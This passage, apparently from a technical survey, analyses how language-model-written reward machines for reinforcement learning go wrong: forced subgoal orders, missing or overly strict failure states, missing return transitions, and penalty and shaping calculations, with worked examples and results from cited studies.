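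With the lasting version, the wood-first chain does not delay the reward in Layout 1. The agent picks up the iron at step 2, and the machine stays in the same state. At step 8 the agent picks up the wood, and the machine moves to the state that waits for iron. The agent is still carrying the iron at step 9, so the machine moves on again, and the agent earns the reward when it reaches the workbench at step 10.

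If the iron disappears when collected, the agent can never complete the task. It has to cross cell 2, where the iron is, to reach the wood, and it collects an item by standing on its cell, so it always takes the iron first. The machine doesn't change state when this happens. Once the agent has collected the wood, the machine requires iron, but none is left.

| The proposition iron is true | Layout 1, wood-first chain | Layout 2, wood-first chain |
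|---|---|---|
| while the agent carries iron | 10 steps, 0.349 | 12 steps, 0.282 |
| while the agent stands on the iron's cell | 22 steps, 0.098 | 16 steps, 0.185 |
| only at the step when the agent picks up the iron, which then vanishes | never, 0 | never, 0 |

The reference machine gives 0.349 in Layout 1 and 0.282 in Layout 2 under all three meanings.

In the last row, the machine does not signal that the task has become impossible. It stays in the state that waits for iron until the episode times out. If the machine also gave a reward of 0.2 for each item, the agent would earn 0.2 × 0.9⁸ = 0.086 for the wood in Layout 1 and could earn nothing more.

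A fixed order does less harm when picking something up takes a separate action, as it does in MiniWorld-Pickup, one of Parac and Ardon's three test environments. An agent there can walk past an object and come back for it, so a chain leaves one route to success. But the agent would have to find that route, and early pickups would ruin many of its episodes. In Levina and colleagues' box task, the agent can't pass a box's cell by walking through it and collect the box later, because entering the cell collects the box and makes it disappear.

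Lasting propositions may still delay the machine by a few steps. For example, a chain may require the agent to unlock the drawer, open it, unlock the window and open the window, in that order. If the agent starts with the window, it finishes by opening the drawer, and the machine then needs two more steps to register that the window is unlocked and open. At γ = 0.99, this reduces the discounted reward by about 2%. The delay does no other harm as long as the window stays open in the meantime.

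### One small machine per subgoal

The full table is hard to write only if it has to be written as one table. RM-VLM instead joins small machines with a cross-product, which runs them all on the same trace. For two machines with transition functions δ₁ and δ₂, a state of the product is a pair (u, v), and a set of true propositions L moves it to (δ₁(u, L), δ₂(v, L)). The product accepts once both machines have accepted and rejects as soon as either rejects.

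The wood-and-iron task looks like a poor candidate, because the workbench depends on both items. It can still be split into "wood, then workbench" and "iron, then workbench":

```
Machine W                 Machine I
(u0, wood)  -> u1         (u0, iron)  -> u1
(u1, bench) -> uA         (u1, bench) -> uA
(u0, lava)  -> uR         (u0, lava)  -> uR
(u1, lava)  -> uR         (u1, lava)  -> uR
```

On the shortest solution in Layout 2, the two machines run as follows.

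| Step | Event | Machine W | Machine I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | iron | u0 | u1 |
| 4 | workbench | u0 | uA |
| 8 | wood | u1 | uA |
| 12 | workbench | uA | uA |

Both machines have accepted at step 12, the same step as the reference machine. The timing matches on every trace because the later of the two accepts at the first visit to the workbench after the agent has both items. Neither machine's transitions depend on the other item, so neither can force an order. For six items, six such machines need 12 transitions to record progress, compared with 193 in a single table.

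The program that joins the machines should give the reward only once all of them have accepted. If each machine gave its own reward of 1, the agent in Layout 2 would earn a reward at step 4 with half of the task undone.

Not counting rejection, the product also has nine states to the reference's five, because the product distinguishes, for example, "wood" from "wood, then a useless visit to the workbench". The extra states are harmless, and a standard program can merge them.

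UML diagrams represent the same idea with parallel regions, in which two parts of a machine run side by side. Language models have used these regions badly. Using a single-prompt method, Abdulkarim and colleagues measured F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.19 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the exercises contained only 11 such regions.

### Twelve tasks, written whole and in parts

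Parac and Ardon directly compared the two ways of writing a machine on four tasks in each of three environments. GeoGrid is the grid of coloured shapes that Li and colleagues used. In OGBench-Scene, a robot arm handles a drawer, a window, their locks and a cube. MiniWorld-Pickup is a 3D room with coloured boxes and balls. Gemma-4-31B wrote a machine for each task ten times.

The prompts described the scene and its physical constraints, such as a drawer that has to be unlocked before it opens. In one version, the model wrote a separate machine for each independent subgoal. The prompt defined two subgoals as independent if neither has to come before the other and neither's propositions constrain the other. In the other version, the model wrote one machine for the whole task and was instructed to make it handle every valid order.

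A program then joined the small machines by cross-product and compared each result with an expert's machine. Two machines counted as equivalent if they had the same minimal accepting sequences of up to 15 steps. For the looping task, the program compared the sequences that complete one cycle. The test did not check rewards.

The model received the experts' propositions for the first two columns of results. For the last column, it wrote its own propositions and then one machine per subgoal.

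| Environment | Task | Order of subgoals | One machine per subgoal | One whole machine | Per subgoal, own propositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid | Sequence | fixed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GeoGrid | Loop | fixed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GeoGrid | Logic (six objects) | partly free | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| GeoGrid | Safety | fixed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OGBench-Scene | Open drawer and window | partly free | 10 | 0 | 8 |
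| OGBench-Scene | Close and lock both | partly free | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| OGBench-Scene | Cube in drawer | fixed by physics | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| OGBench-Scene | Cube in drawer, open window | partly free | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | Sequence | fixed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | Logic (six objects) | partly free | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | Safety | fixed | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup | Alternation | fixed | 10 | 10 | 9 |
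| Total | | | 120 of 120 | 87 of 120 | 114 of 120 |

The whole automaton was correct in 69 of 70 runs on tasks with a fixed order, and in 18 of 50 on tasks with some freedom. In one task, putting a cube in a drawer takes three steps in a physically fixed order (unlock, open, put in), and the model always got it right. A second task adds two steps for a window, which can fall anywhere among the first three. This allows ten valid orders, and the model always failed.

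Freedom of order can't be the whole explanation, though, because the six-object task has eight valid orders and the whole machine was still right in 18 of 20 runs. The robot tasks also differ because their propositions are lasting and reversible. For example, the arm can close a drawer that it has opened. The prompts told the model to write a backward transition wherever a condition could become false again. The drawer and the window each have three stages (locked, unlocked, open), with two forward and two backward transitions, so two separate machines need eight transitions in total. A single machine for both has nine states and needs 22 transitions if only one thing changes per step, or 37 if the drawer and the window can change together. The model may have recognized that the order was free and still made errors in a table of that size.

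Parac and Ardon don't describe the 33 faulty whole machines, so it's unclear how many were chains. The test is also strict about timing. A chain for the drawer and the window would fail because it accepts some traces two steps late, even though an agent trained on it would lose very little. Zero out of ten therefore means that the machines weren't equivalent to the expert's, though they could still have been useful for training.

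When the model wrote its own propositions, the machines failed twice on the drawer and window, three times on the six objects in MiniWorld-Pickup and once on Alternation. All six failures came from the malformed machines mentioned earlier, so they don't look like ordering errors either. The same model had to translate each of its propositions into the experts' terms for the test, and a mistake there could also have affected a score.

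The perfect score for small machines is strong evidence that splitting the task helps, since the two prompts were otherwise the same. It is weaker evidence that splitting would help on other tasks, because the twelve tasks are short and the prompts contain advice that fits them closely. For instance, one line explains that a guard on colour alone matches two objects in the room.

### All plans against one plan

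A program can also work out the orders itself from a planning description, which lists what must be true before each action and what becomes true after it. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. In its example, which is close to the wood-and-iron task, the agent needs a bridge and can make either an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed.

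A sequential plan lists the actions in one order, such as wood, iron, factory. A partial-order plan lists the actions and only the order constraints that matter, here that wood and iron both come before the factory. The bridge task has four sequential plans and two partial-order plans, and the maximally permissive machine accepts them all. Someone who describes "get wood" and "use factory" separately never has to think about their order.

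Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under the machine for all plans is at least as good as the best policy under a machine for one partial-order plan, which in turn is at least as good as the best policy under a machine for one of that plan's sequences. This holds because every way of earning the reward from the more restrictive machine also earns it from the more permissive one. The theorem covers machines that give their reward only at the end. In Layout 1, the reference machine corresponds to a partial-order plan and the two chains to its sequences. The values are 0.349 for the reference, 0.349 for iron first and 0.098 for wood first.

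The guarantee depends on the description of the actions. If that description leaves out grass, the machine has no transition for the rope bridge, and the agent has to build the iron one even when grass is nearby. Excluding a whole method in this way is an error related to over-sequencing.

Experiments compared the three kinds of machine in CraftWorld, a grid world of 41 by 41 cells, on three tasks: making a bridge, using a bridge to fetch gold, and fetching either gold or a gem. Each agent trained for 10 million steps on each of ten maps. In all three tasks, the permissive machine led to the highest reward, followed by the partial-order plans and then the sequences. On one map for the gold-or-gem task, the agent with the permissive machine and the agent whose machine contained only the gem plan both fetched the gem in 60 steps. An agent restricted to fetching gold with a rope bridge took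 63 steps, and one restricted to fetching it with an iron bridge never completed the task.

Part of the advantage comes from the experiment's design. The maps were chosen so that the best plan depended on where the agent started, and the single-plan curves combine results from agents with suitable plans and agents with unsuitable ones. On a map with one clearly best plan, a machine for that plan would do just as well, as the gem example shows.

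### The case for a fixed order

The agent also learned most slowly with the permissive machine. In all three tasks it needed more training to level off than the agents with a single plan, and the gap was widest in the gold-or-gem task, which has the most plans. Varricchione and colleagues see this as a trade-off between solution quality and the amount of training experience needed, and they recommend their method when quality matters most.

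Allowing any order slows learning because the agent has more values to learn and no single next target. On a grid of 64 cells with six objects, it learns values for 64 cells × 64 machine states = 4,096 pairs. A chain has seven states, so the agent learns only 64 × 7 = 448 values. Some of the slowdown may also come from how the machine is built, since it records the order in which the agent collected its items. For the bridge task, this gives nine states where seven would be enough.

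A fixed order makes learning easier only if it suits the map. Suppose the agent that moves at random in Layout 1 now turns round at both ends. When it first reaches the workbench, after 100 steps on average, it has passed both items, so the reference machine and the iron-first chain both give the reward. The wood-first chain makes the first reward worth less and also delays it, because the agent must walk to the wood (64 steps on average), back to the iron (60) and on to the workbench (96), for a total of 220.

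Levina and colleagues try to keep the speed of a chain without forcing a single order. Their agent learns one policy for each subgoal, such as "go to box 2", so the number of policies grows with the number of subgoals instead of the number of subsets. A separate table records how many steps the agent has needed to finish from each possible choice of next subgoal. In their example with two boxes, starting with box 1 takes 12 steps and starting with box 2 takes 10, so the agent starts with box 2. With eight boxes, this method reached an optimal policy, while a hierarchical method that had learned fastest with two boxes failed. To shorten the task description, the user can replace the boxes with a single counter of boxes still to collect. This is safe because each box disappears when the agent collects it. The same counter would be wrong in the corridors, where the agent could count the iron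 twice.

A designer who knows a good order can also encourage it with potential-based shaping instead of fixing it in the transition table. The machine accepts both orders, but uI has a higher potential than uW, which steers early exploration towards the iron. If the map favours the wood, the agent can still learn to take it first.

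## Missing and unnecessary failure states

A machine that accepts every valid order of the subgoals must still reject runs that should not count as successes. Those runs belong in the rejecting state, which Parac and colleagues define as indicating "unrecoverable failure". The machine never leaves this state, so it cannot reach the accepting state whatever the agent does afterwards.

Some runs fail because the agent breaks a prohibition. In the wood-and-iron task, an agent that crosses lava can still walk on to the workbench. The run fails only because the task description rules out lava, so the machine has to record the failure. Other runs fail because the agent reaches a dead end, where it has broken no rule but can no longer finish. If the map has a single piece of wood and the agent drops it down a well, no sequence of actions leads to success.

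*Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and as dead if none does. A rejecting state is dead, and a program can list a machine's dead states by searching its transitions. This search can't find dead ends in the environment. For example, after the wood has gone down the well, the machine may be in uI, which is live because the transition table still has a path through wood and the workbench.

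Whether a machine has to reject a run that can no longer reach the goal depends on the environment. Parac and colleagues define a dead-end trace as one on which the episode has terminated without reaching the goal. If the environment lets such a run continue, its trace is incomplete, and a machine that stays in uI is valid.

### Rejecting, penalising and ending the episode

A one-off penalty is a negative reward on a transition. The machine can still reach its accepting state afterwards, so a run that crosses lava earns less reward but can still count as a success. A rejecting state stops all later reward from the machine. Ending the episode stops all later reward from any source, and the environment or the training program controls when that happens.

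RM-VLM ends the episode when the machine rejects a run. In ARM-FM, only the environment ends the episode, so an agent whose machine had rejected the run would keep acting and could still collect the environment's own reward.

A missing rejecting state matters when the episode continues after the agent steps on lava. If the environment ends the episode there, a machine without a rejecting state trains the agent just as well, because the agent can earn nothing more.

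### The price of a missing lava rule

In a new map, Layout 3, the iron and the wood lie on the agent's first two steps, and a strip of lava separates them from the workbench. The straight route crosses the lava at step 4 and reaches the workbench at step 6. The route around the lava takes 10 steps.

With the reference machine, the straight route is worth 0 and the safe route 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. Without uR and the four lava lines, the else rule keeps the machine in its current state when the agent steps on lava, so the straight route is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531. If the machine is the only source of reward, the agent learns to cross the lava, and the machine counts every run as a success.

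A designer could try to fix this with a penalty p for each step onto lava. The straight route is then worth 0.9⁶ − p × 0.9⁴, which is less than the safe route's 0.349 once p exceeds 0.279. In general, if the straight route takes m steps and crosses lava at step k, and the safe route takes n steps, p must exceed 0.9^(m−k) − 0.9^(n−k).

| Map | Straight route | Lava at step | Safe route | Penalty must exceed |
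|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0.279 |
| Lava next to the start | 6 | 1 | 10 | 0.203 |
| Longer way around | 6 | 4 | 20 | 0.625 |
| Lava next to the workbench, much longer way around | 6 | 5 | 30 | 0.828 |

A penalty of 0.3 keeps the agent off the lava on the upper two maps but not on the others. The threshold also depends on the discount factor, and at γ = 0.99 it is only 0.039 for Layout 3.

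A penalty of 1 would be enough on all four maps, because the only reward ahead of the agent is 1 and lies at least one step away. If the machine gives a larger reward, or the environment adds its own, the penalty has to grow too. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves for control problems that any large enough penalty gives behaviour that is both safe and optimal, but the designer still has to find out how large is enough. With a rejecting state, the agent loses whatever reward it could still have received from the machine, so the designer doesn't have to work out the size of a penalty.

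Potential-based shaping can penalize that loss immediately. Parac and Ardon score each machine state by its distance from the reward, discounting by 0.9 per transition, and set terminal states to 0. In the reference machine, uWI scores 0.9, so an agent that steps on lava there receives −0.9.

Whether the rejecting state keeps the agent off the lava can still depend on the map, though. Suppose the environment adds a reward of 1 for using the workbench with both items, even if the agent has crossed lava. In Layout 3, the safe route earns both rewards, for a total of 2 × 0.349 = 0.697, while the straight route earns only the environment's reward, worth 0.531. If the safe route takes 14 steps, it earns only 0.458, so the agent crosses the lava. The training program can prevent this by ending the episode when the machine rejects.

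Accidents are another exception, because a rejecting state alone makes deliberate violations worthless but doesn't stop the agent from taking risks. Suppose the lava has a narrow gap on the straight route, where the agent slips in 10% of its attempts. Even with the rejecting state, the route through the gap is worth 0.9 × 0.531 = 0.478, so the agent prefers it to the safe route and fails in one episode out of ten. To make the agent choose the safe route, the penalty for entering uR would have to be more than 1.98. If the agent slipped in only 1% of attempts, the penalty would have to be more than 27, since it would apply so rarely. Whoever wrote "never step on lava" has to decide whether a 1% risk is acceptable.

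### Dead ends and the yellow circle

A missing rejecting state does less damage at a dead end, where the task can no longer be completed. When the machine gives reward only for completing the task, the run earns 0 whether or not the machine rejects it, so the best behaviour stays the same. However, the agent wastes training steps. If episodes last up to 200 steps and an untrained agent usually reaches a dead end after 20, it spends nine tenths of its experience where no action can earn reward. A rejecting state that ended the episode would give it ten attempts in the same number of steps.

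XLand-MiniGrid, from which Creus Castanyer and colleagues drew 1,000 tasks, has dead ends of this kind. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each task has a goal and rules that change objects when the agent interacts with them. The agent sees neither the goal nor the rules and receives one reward at the end if it succeeds. This design comes from an earlier environment, XLand. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an XLand test task with three hidden rules, two of which make the task unsolvable when triggered.

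In Creus Castanyer and colleagues' sample task, the agent must put a blue pyramid near a purple square to create a red circle, then move the circle to a green goal. The map also contains a yellow circle, a distractor that can make the task unsolvable. They don't give the rule responsible, but it could be a type on their list in which the environment replaces one of two particular objects with a new object and removes the other when the two are on neighbouring cells. If the yellow circle reacted with the blue pyramid in this way, the pyramid would be gone and the agent could never make the red circle.

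A machine for this task with a failure state might have these lines:

```
(u0, red_circle_exists) -> u1
(u0, pyramid_or_square_gone) -> uR
(u1, red_circle_at_goal) -> uA
(u1, red_circle_gone) -> uR
```

The guards that lead to uR are easy to get wrong. Making the red circle uses up the pyramid and the square, so in u0 the circle can appear in the same step that they disappear, and the failure guard needs the extra condition that no red circle exists. The labelling code can also cause false failures. When the agent picks up an object in these grid worlds, the object moves from the grid into the agent's possession. Code that searches only the grid would label the pyramid as gone as soon as the agent picked it up, and the machine would reject every run at its first useful step.

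That mistake is worse than having no failure state. Without uR, the machine would give no signal when the agent ruined the task, but it would still accept every success. Creus Castanyer and colleagues print none of the machines for these 1,000 tasks, so readers can't tell how many had failure states or how many of those states were right. Even a correct uR would not shorten hopeless episodes in their set-up, because the machine can't end them.

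### Rejecting a slip that the agent could undo

A failure state is unnecessary if the agent could still have finished the task. Suppose the agent carries its items and can drop them, and a language model adds the line `(uWI, dropped_wood) -> uR`. The agent could pick the wood up again, which would take two steps.

On one map, a ten-step route leads over rough ground, where the agent drops the wood once in 40% of its attempts. A smooth route takes 14 steps. If the machine let the agent recover, which takes two more steps, the rough route would be worth 0.6 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.9¹² = 0.322, against 0.9¹⁴ = 0.229 for the smooth route. With the extra line, the rough route is worth only 0.6 × 0.349 = 0.209, so the agent takes the smooth route, which is four steps longer, to avoid a slip that would have added two steps. If the rejecting state also ends the episode, the agent never gets to practise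 picking the wood up again.

The same event can make a task impossible in one environment and be harmless in another. In Parac and Ardon's grid world, GeoGrid, one task is to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. An agent that visits the blue triangle too early can return to it later. In MiniWorld-Pickup, their 3D room, the corresponding task is to pick up a red, a green and a blue box. Objects vanish when the agent picks them up, so an agent that takes the blue box first can no longer complete the task. Their prompt for this environment therefore requires a transition to the rejecting state on every pickup other than the next expected one, whenever the task specifies a strict order.

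An automaton that treats every out-of-order pickup as a failure may reject runs that the command allows. In one task, an agent must pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball, in that order, in a room with three balls. If the agent picks up two balls by mistake, it can still take a box and then the third ball, which gives the required order with one extra pickup. The automaton would reject this run at the second ball. Whether that is an error depends on whether "in that order" forbids other pickups in between, which the command doesn't specify.

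### When failing early pays

So far, the only downside of moving has been delay. Designers often add a small penalty per step to encourage short routes. A rejecting state with no penalty of its own can then become attractive to the agent, because entering it stops the step penalties.

Suppose every step in Layout 3 costs 0.2 and the episode ends when the machine accepts or rejects. The safe route earns 0.349 and has discounted costs of 1.172, for a total of −0.824. Walking straight into the lava takes four steps and totals −0.619, so the agent does better by failing. To make the safe route best again, the penalty for entering uR must exceed 0.312, and this threshold depends on the map, as the one-off penalty did. If each step costs 0.1 instead, no penalty is needed, because the safe route totals −0.238 and the lava route totals −0.310.

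In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) give a smaller example without discounting. The agent can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one, and each step has a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1, the best policy goes there immediately. That penalty has to exceed 2 for the best policy to go to the goal instead.

They also derive the threshold for the general case, where the agent's moves may not always work. The reward for entering an unsafe state must lie below

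min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) × D / C}

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the environment. D is the largest expected number of steps in an episode among policies that are guaranteed to finish. C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of avoiding failure, and is 1 when every move works as intended. In the small example, (−1 − 0) × 2 / 1 gives −2. As moves become less reliable, C shrinks and the penalty must grow.

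Few designers know D and C in advance. The agent in ROSARL estimates the penalty while it learns, from the difference between the lowest and highest values it has found so far. Setting a huge penalty to be safe can lengthen training, as large penalties did when Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested values between 0 and 5 in a grid world with lava. In that world, a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time.

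### What the output formats ask for

The format a language model has to fill in may affect whether it writes a failure state. Four published formats differ in how they treat failure states.

| Source | Accepting state | Rejecting state | What the format does with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues (ARM-FM) | no field | no field | penalties on transitions |
| Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues (LARL-RM) | the last state generated | no field | nothing |
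| Shelat and colleagues | a list | no field | needs an ordinary state, since the table must be complete |
| Parac and Ardon (RM-VLM) | always uA | always uR | transitions to uR |

The ARM-FM prompt instructs the critic to suggest additions for "under-penalized failure modes" but never mentions a failure state. None of the six machines that Creus Castanyer and colleagues print has one, although several deduct reward for losing a key or dropping an object.

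LARL-RM, by Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues, builds one state for each step in the language model's instructions and makes the last state the only accepting one. If the last step described what happens after a violation, the automaton would accept violations. Omitting failure states does no lasting harm in LARL-RM, because the automaton serves only as a hint.

Parac and Ardon go furthest. Their prompt fixes the names uA and uR for every machine, although their formal definition makes both ending states optional. They tell the model to encode any constraint that holds throughout the task, such as never picking something up, as transitions to uR inside the main machine. For repeating tasks, they allow rejecting states only if the description explicitly mentions something to avoid.

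With these instructions, Gemma-4-31B wrote a correct machine in 59 of 60 runs on the two tasks with a prohibition. One was to visit a red, a blue and a green object while avoiding triangles, and the other was to pick up a red, a blue and a green ball without picking up a box.

Missing failure states occur together with ARM-FM's format, but the evidence doesn't show that the format causes models to omit them. The six printed machines are for tasks such as opening doors, mining a diamond and moving objects with a robot arm. None of the task descriptions forbids anything, so a machine without uR can be correct for each task. The format can also express a rejecting state, as the reference machine for the wood-and-iron task shows. RM-VLM differs from ARM-FM not only in the names of its states but also in its model, its tasks and its explicit instruction about prohibitions.

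An explicit failure state doesn't guarantee correct rejection either. Shelat and colleagues required a complete table and a list of accepting states. In one of their published outputs, for strings that start with b and end with ab, the model wrote a failure state and sent every string starting with a there. The automaton still accepted wrong strings because the model had dropped the condition on the ending. The most plausible guess is that the instruction about prohibitions helps more than the names, since it leaves the model less to infer, but nobody has run the same prohibited-action tasks with and without each of them.

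### Training with a rejecting state

Parac and Ardon also trained agents on the two tasks with prohibitions, using machines written by experts. These agents succeeded in 95% of episodes in the grid world and 56% in the 3D room. The best method without a machine, in which a vision-language model judged whether the whole task was complete, reached 15% in the grid world and 18% in the 3D room.

Wrong labels don't explain the weaker result in the 3D room, since perfect labels raised it only to 58%. The agent reached 74% on a similar task in which it had to pick up three boxes in order but no pickup was forbidden. Parac and Ardon don't separate episodes that ended in a forbidden pickup from those in which the agent ran out of time, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the prohibition.

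A rejecting state also makes the machine more sensitive to false alarms, because the machine can't leave it. If a labelling function falsely reports lava at 2% of steps, the machine enters uR by mistake in 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% of episodes where the agent takes the ten-step safe route in Layout 3. Parac and Ardon also ran their label-flipping test on the grid-world task that forbids triangles. At a 5% flip rate, a machine that treated every label as true was in a wrong state in 64% of episodes, and the agent's success rate fell to 42%. When they tracked a probability for each machine state, using the model's information about which labels can occur together, the agent succeeded in 79% of episodes.

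## Missing or misdirected transitions for lost progress

An agent can lose something it still needs without failing the task. For example, it may put down a key before opening the door, or a robot gripper may drop its object. Since the agent can recover, the automaton needs a transition back to an earlier state. A language model may omit this transition, make it lead to the wrong state, or leave out the negative reward that cancels the reward for the lost progress.

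Creus Castanver and colleagues report an omission in GPT-4o's first machine for UnlockPickup, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a locked door and pick up a box in the next room. The machine had no transition for an agent that dropped the key after picking it up. After a person pointed this out, GPT-4o added the transition, and the agent then solved the task. The researchers don't say how an agent performed with the first machine, so the omission's effect on performance is unclear.

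### When the machine misses a loss

The missing transition for a lost key probably did little harm in UnlockPickup. The door can't open without the key, so a machine that stays in its "has key" state still can't move on until the agent has fetched the key again. It accepts the same traces, and the best behaviour doesn't change. But the guidance gets worse, because an agent that has dropped the key still receives the instruction for opening the door and gets no reward for going back for the key. The KeyCorridor machine has no transition for a lost key either, and its agents reached near-perfect reward.

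The omission does more harm when nothing in the environment checks for the lost item. Suppose that in the wood-and-iron task, `wood` and `iron` stay true while the agent holds those items. In Layout 1 it has both by step 8. At step 9, one cell short of the workbench, it drops the wood. Picking the wood up again takes two steps, so the correct run reaches the workbench at step 12. The table gives the discounted reward at γ = 0.9 for four versions of the machine. They differ only in where `dropped_wood`, which is true only at the step when the agent drops the wood, leads from uWI.

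| `dropped_wood` leads from uWI to | Agent leaves the wood behind | Agent picks it up again |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere (no transition) | 0.349 | 0.282 |
| uI (correct) | 0 | 0.282 |
| uW | 0.314 | 0.282 |
| u0 | 0 | 0.282 |

Without the transition for losing wood, an agent under machine-only reward learns to leave the wood on the floor. A mistaken transition to uW has nearly the same effect. That state means the agent has only wood, the item it just lost. Because the agent still holds the iron, the machine returns to uWI at the next step, and the agent can earn the reward by waiting one step at the workbench. A language model could easily make this mistake, because the names of the states for "lost wood" and "has only wood" differ by a single letter.

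The transition to u0 erases the record of the iron as well as the wood. This is harmless here because `iron` is still true, so the machine moves to uI one step later. If `iron` were true only at the moment of pickup, the agent would have to put the iron down and pick it up again.

Some losses are an expected part of the task and need no transition. In BlockedUnlockPickup, the agent has to move a ball that blocks the door before fetching the key. It can hold only one object, so it must put the ball down to pick up the key, and GPT-4o's machine rightly has no transition for losing the ball. The DoorKey machine likewise has no transition for losing the key once the door is open.

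### What dropping the key should cost

Once a machine has a return transition, the agent can earn the same reward again. Take the 0.1 that the UnlockPickup machine gives for the key, and let each pickup and each drop take one step. If dropping the key costs nothing, the agent collects 0.1 at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which at ARM-FM's γ of 0.99 is worth

0.1 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) = 4.97.

If each drop costs 0.1, the same behaviour is worth

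0.1 × (0.99 − 0.99²) / (1 − 0.99²) = 0.050.

| Machine | Value of endless pickup and drop |
|---|---|
| No return transition | 0.099 |
| Return transition, no penalty | 4.97 |
| Return transition, penalty 0.05 | 2.51 |
| Return transition, penalty 0.1 | 0.050 |

If the rest of the machine gives 0.2 for the door and 1 for the box, finishing earns less than 1.3 from the machine and at most 1 from the environment. An agent that learned the unpenalized loop would never open the door, even if the episode ended after 300 steps, because the loop would still be worth 4.73. Adding the missing transition without a penalty can therefore make the machine worse than leaving it out. The ARM-FM critic's checklist allows regress without a penalty, although it also warns against reward hacking.

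This mistake long predates language models. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example with a bicycle on a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. A designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so without discounting the bicycle gets more reward by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal without punishing it for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

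A penalty can also be too large. The BlockedUnlockPickup machine gives 0.2 for picking up the key and subtracts 0.3 when the agent loses it. The agent can't gain reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, and the correct path incurs no penalty because the agent puts the key down only after unlocking the door, when the machine no longer reacts. But early in training, before the agent has found the later rewards, the penalty can discourage it from picking up the key. If it drops the key before reaching the door in a share q of its attempts, picking it up earns about 0.2 − 0.3q, which is negative when q exceeds two thirds. A penalty of 0.2 would never make the pickup a net loss. The agents in the experiments still solved this task, so the extra 0.1 didn't stop them.

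### Why a little remains, and how to remove it

Discounting makes the loop worth 0.05 even though its reward and penalty are equal. Each reward arrives one step before the matching penalty, so the first pair leaves 0.099 − 0.098 = 0.001, and the later pairs bring the total to 0.05.

An agent has no reason to pursue this remainder, since picking up the key once and keeping it earns 0.099. The same mismatch in timing can change which route the agent takes, though. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.2 for each item in the wood-and-iron task and 1 at the workbench, with γ = 0.9. One route reaches the items at steps 2 and 4 and the workbench at step 12. Another reaches the items at steps 8 and 9 and the workbench at step 10. The discounted return is 0.576 for the slower route and 0.512 for the faster one, whereas with only the workbench reward the returns are 0.282 and 0.349. The item rewards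 therefore make the agent prefer the route that reaches the workbench two steps later, even though the machine has no loop.

Potential-based shaping removes both effects, provided it includes the discount factor γ. It adds a reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is a score the designer assigns to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this reward never changes the best policy, whatever scores the designer chooses. They also proved that with any other added reward, the best policy may do worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

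Give the state without the key a score of 0 and the state with the key a score of 0.1. The formula then sets three rewards:

- Picking up the key gives 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099.
- Dropping it gives 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.
- Each step spent holding it gives 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001.

Picking up the key and dropping it once has a return of 0.99 × 0.099 − 0.99² × 0.1 = 0. Holding the key forever also has a return of 0, because the small penalties for holding it add up to the pickup reward. A machine with matching bonuses and penalties lacks this holding penalty, but an ordinary reward machine can include it as a negative reward on the else line.

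The proof starts by subtracting a state's score from the value of each action there, assuming the best behaviour afterwards. The resulting values satisfy the equation that defines the best values under the shaped reward. Since the same amount is subtracted for every action in the state, the best action stays the best.

Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, calculated the total shaping reward for a run of a reward machine. A run that never reaches the goal earns −Φ(u₀), however many loops it contains. A run that reaches the goal earns the same constant plus an amount that depends only on when it finishes, provided every goal state has the same score Φ. If the scores differ, the agent could prefer one goal state to another for no good reason.

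In one example, a robot has to put three coloured blocks on matching plates, and its machine needs no hand-written return transitions. A program builds the states from feature detectors, which detect facts such as "the gripper holds the red block", and the next state depends only on the facts that hold now. If a block falls, the machine returns to the earlier state at the next step. This works only when the present facts contain everything the task needs, so it doesn't work for a machine that has to record a past visit to the wood.

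The scores can be computed from the machine itself, without a language model or a person. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any transition. They find the best value from each state and use its negative as the score. The shaped rewards can then be positive even for bad events. In their example, the agent must bring coffee to an office without stepping on decorations, and with γ = 0.9, stepping on a decoration at the start earns 0.9. Doing nothing forever earns the same total in small amounts, and delivering the coffee earns more. A critic that checks whether each bad event has a penalty would reject this machine, although its best policy is correct.

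Correct shaping doesn't always speed up learning. Camacho and colleagues found clear gains in two grid worlds and none in a continuous world of moving balls, where the agent used neural networks.

### Proposition 1 and the printed machines

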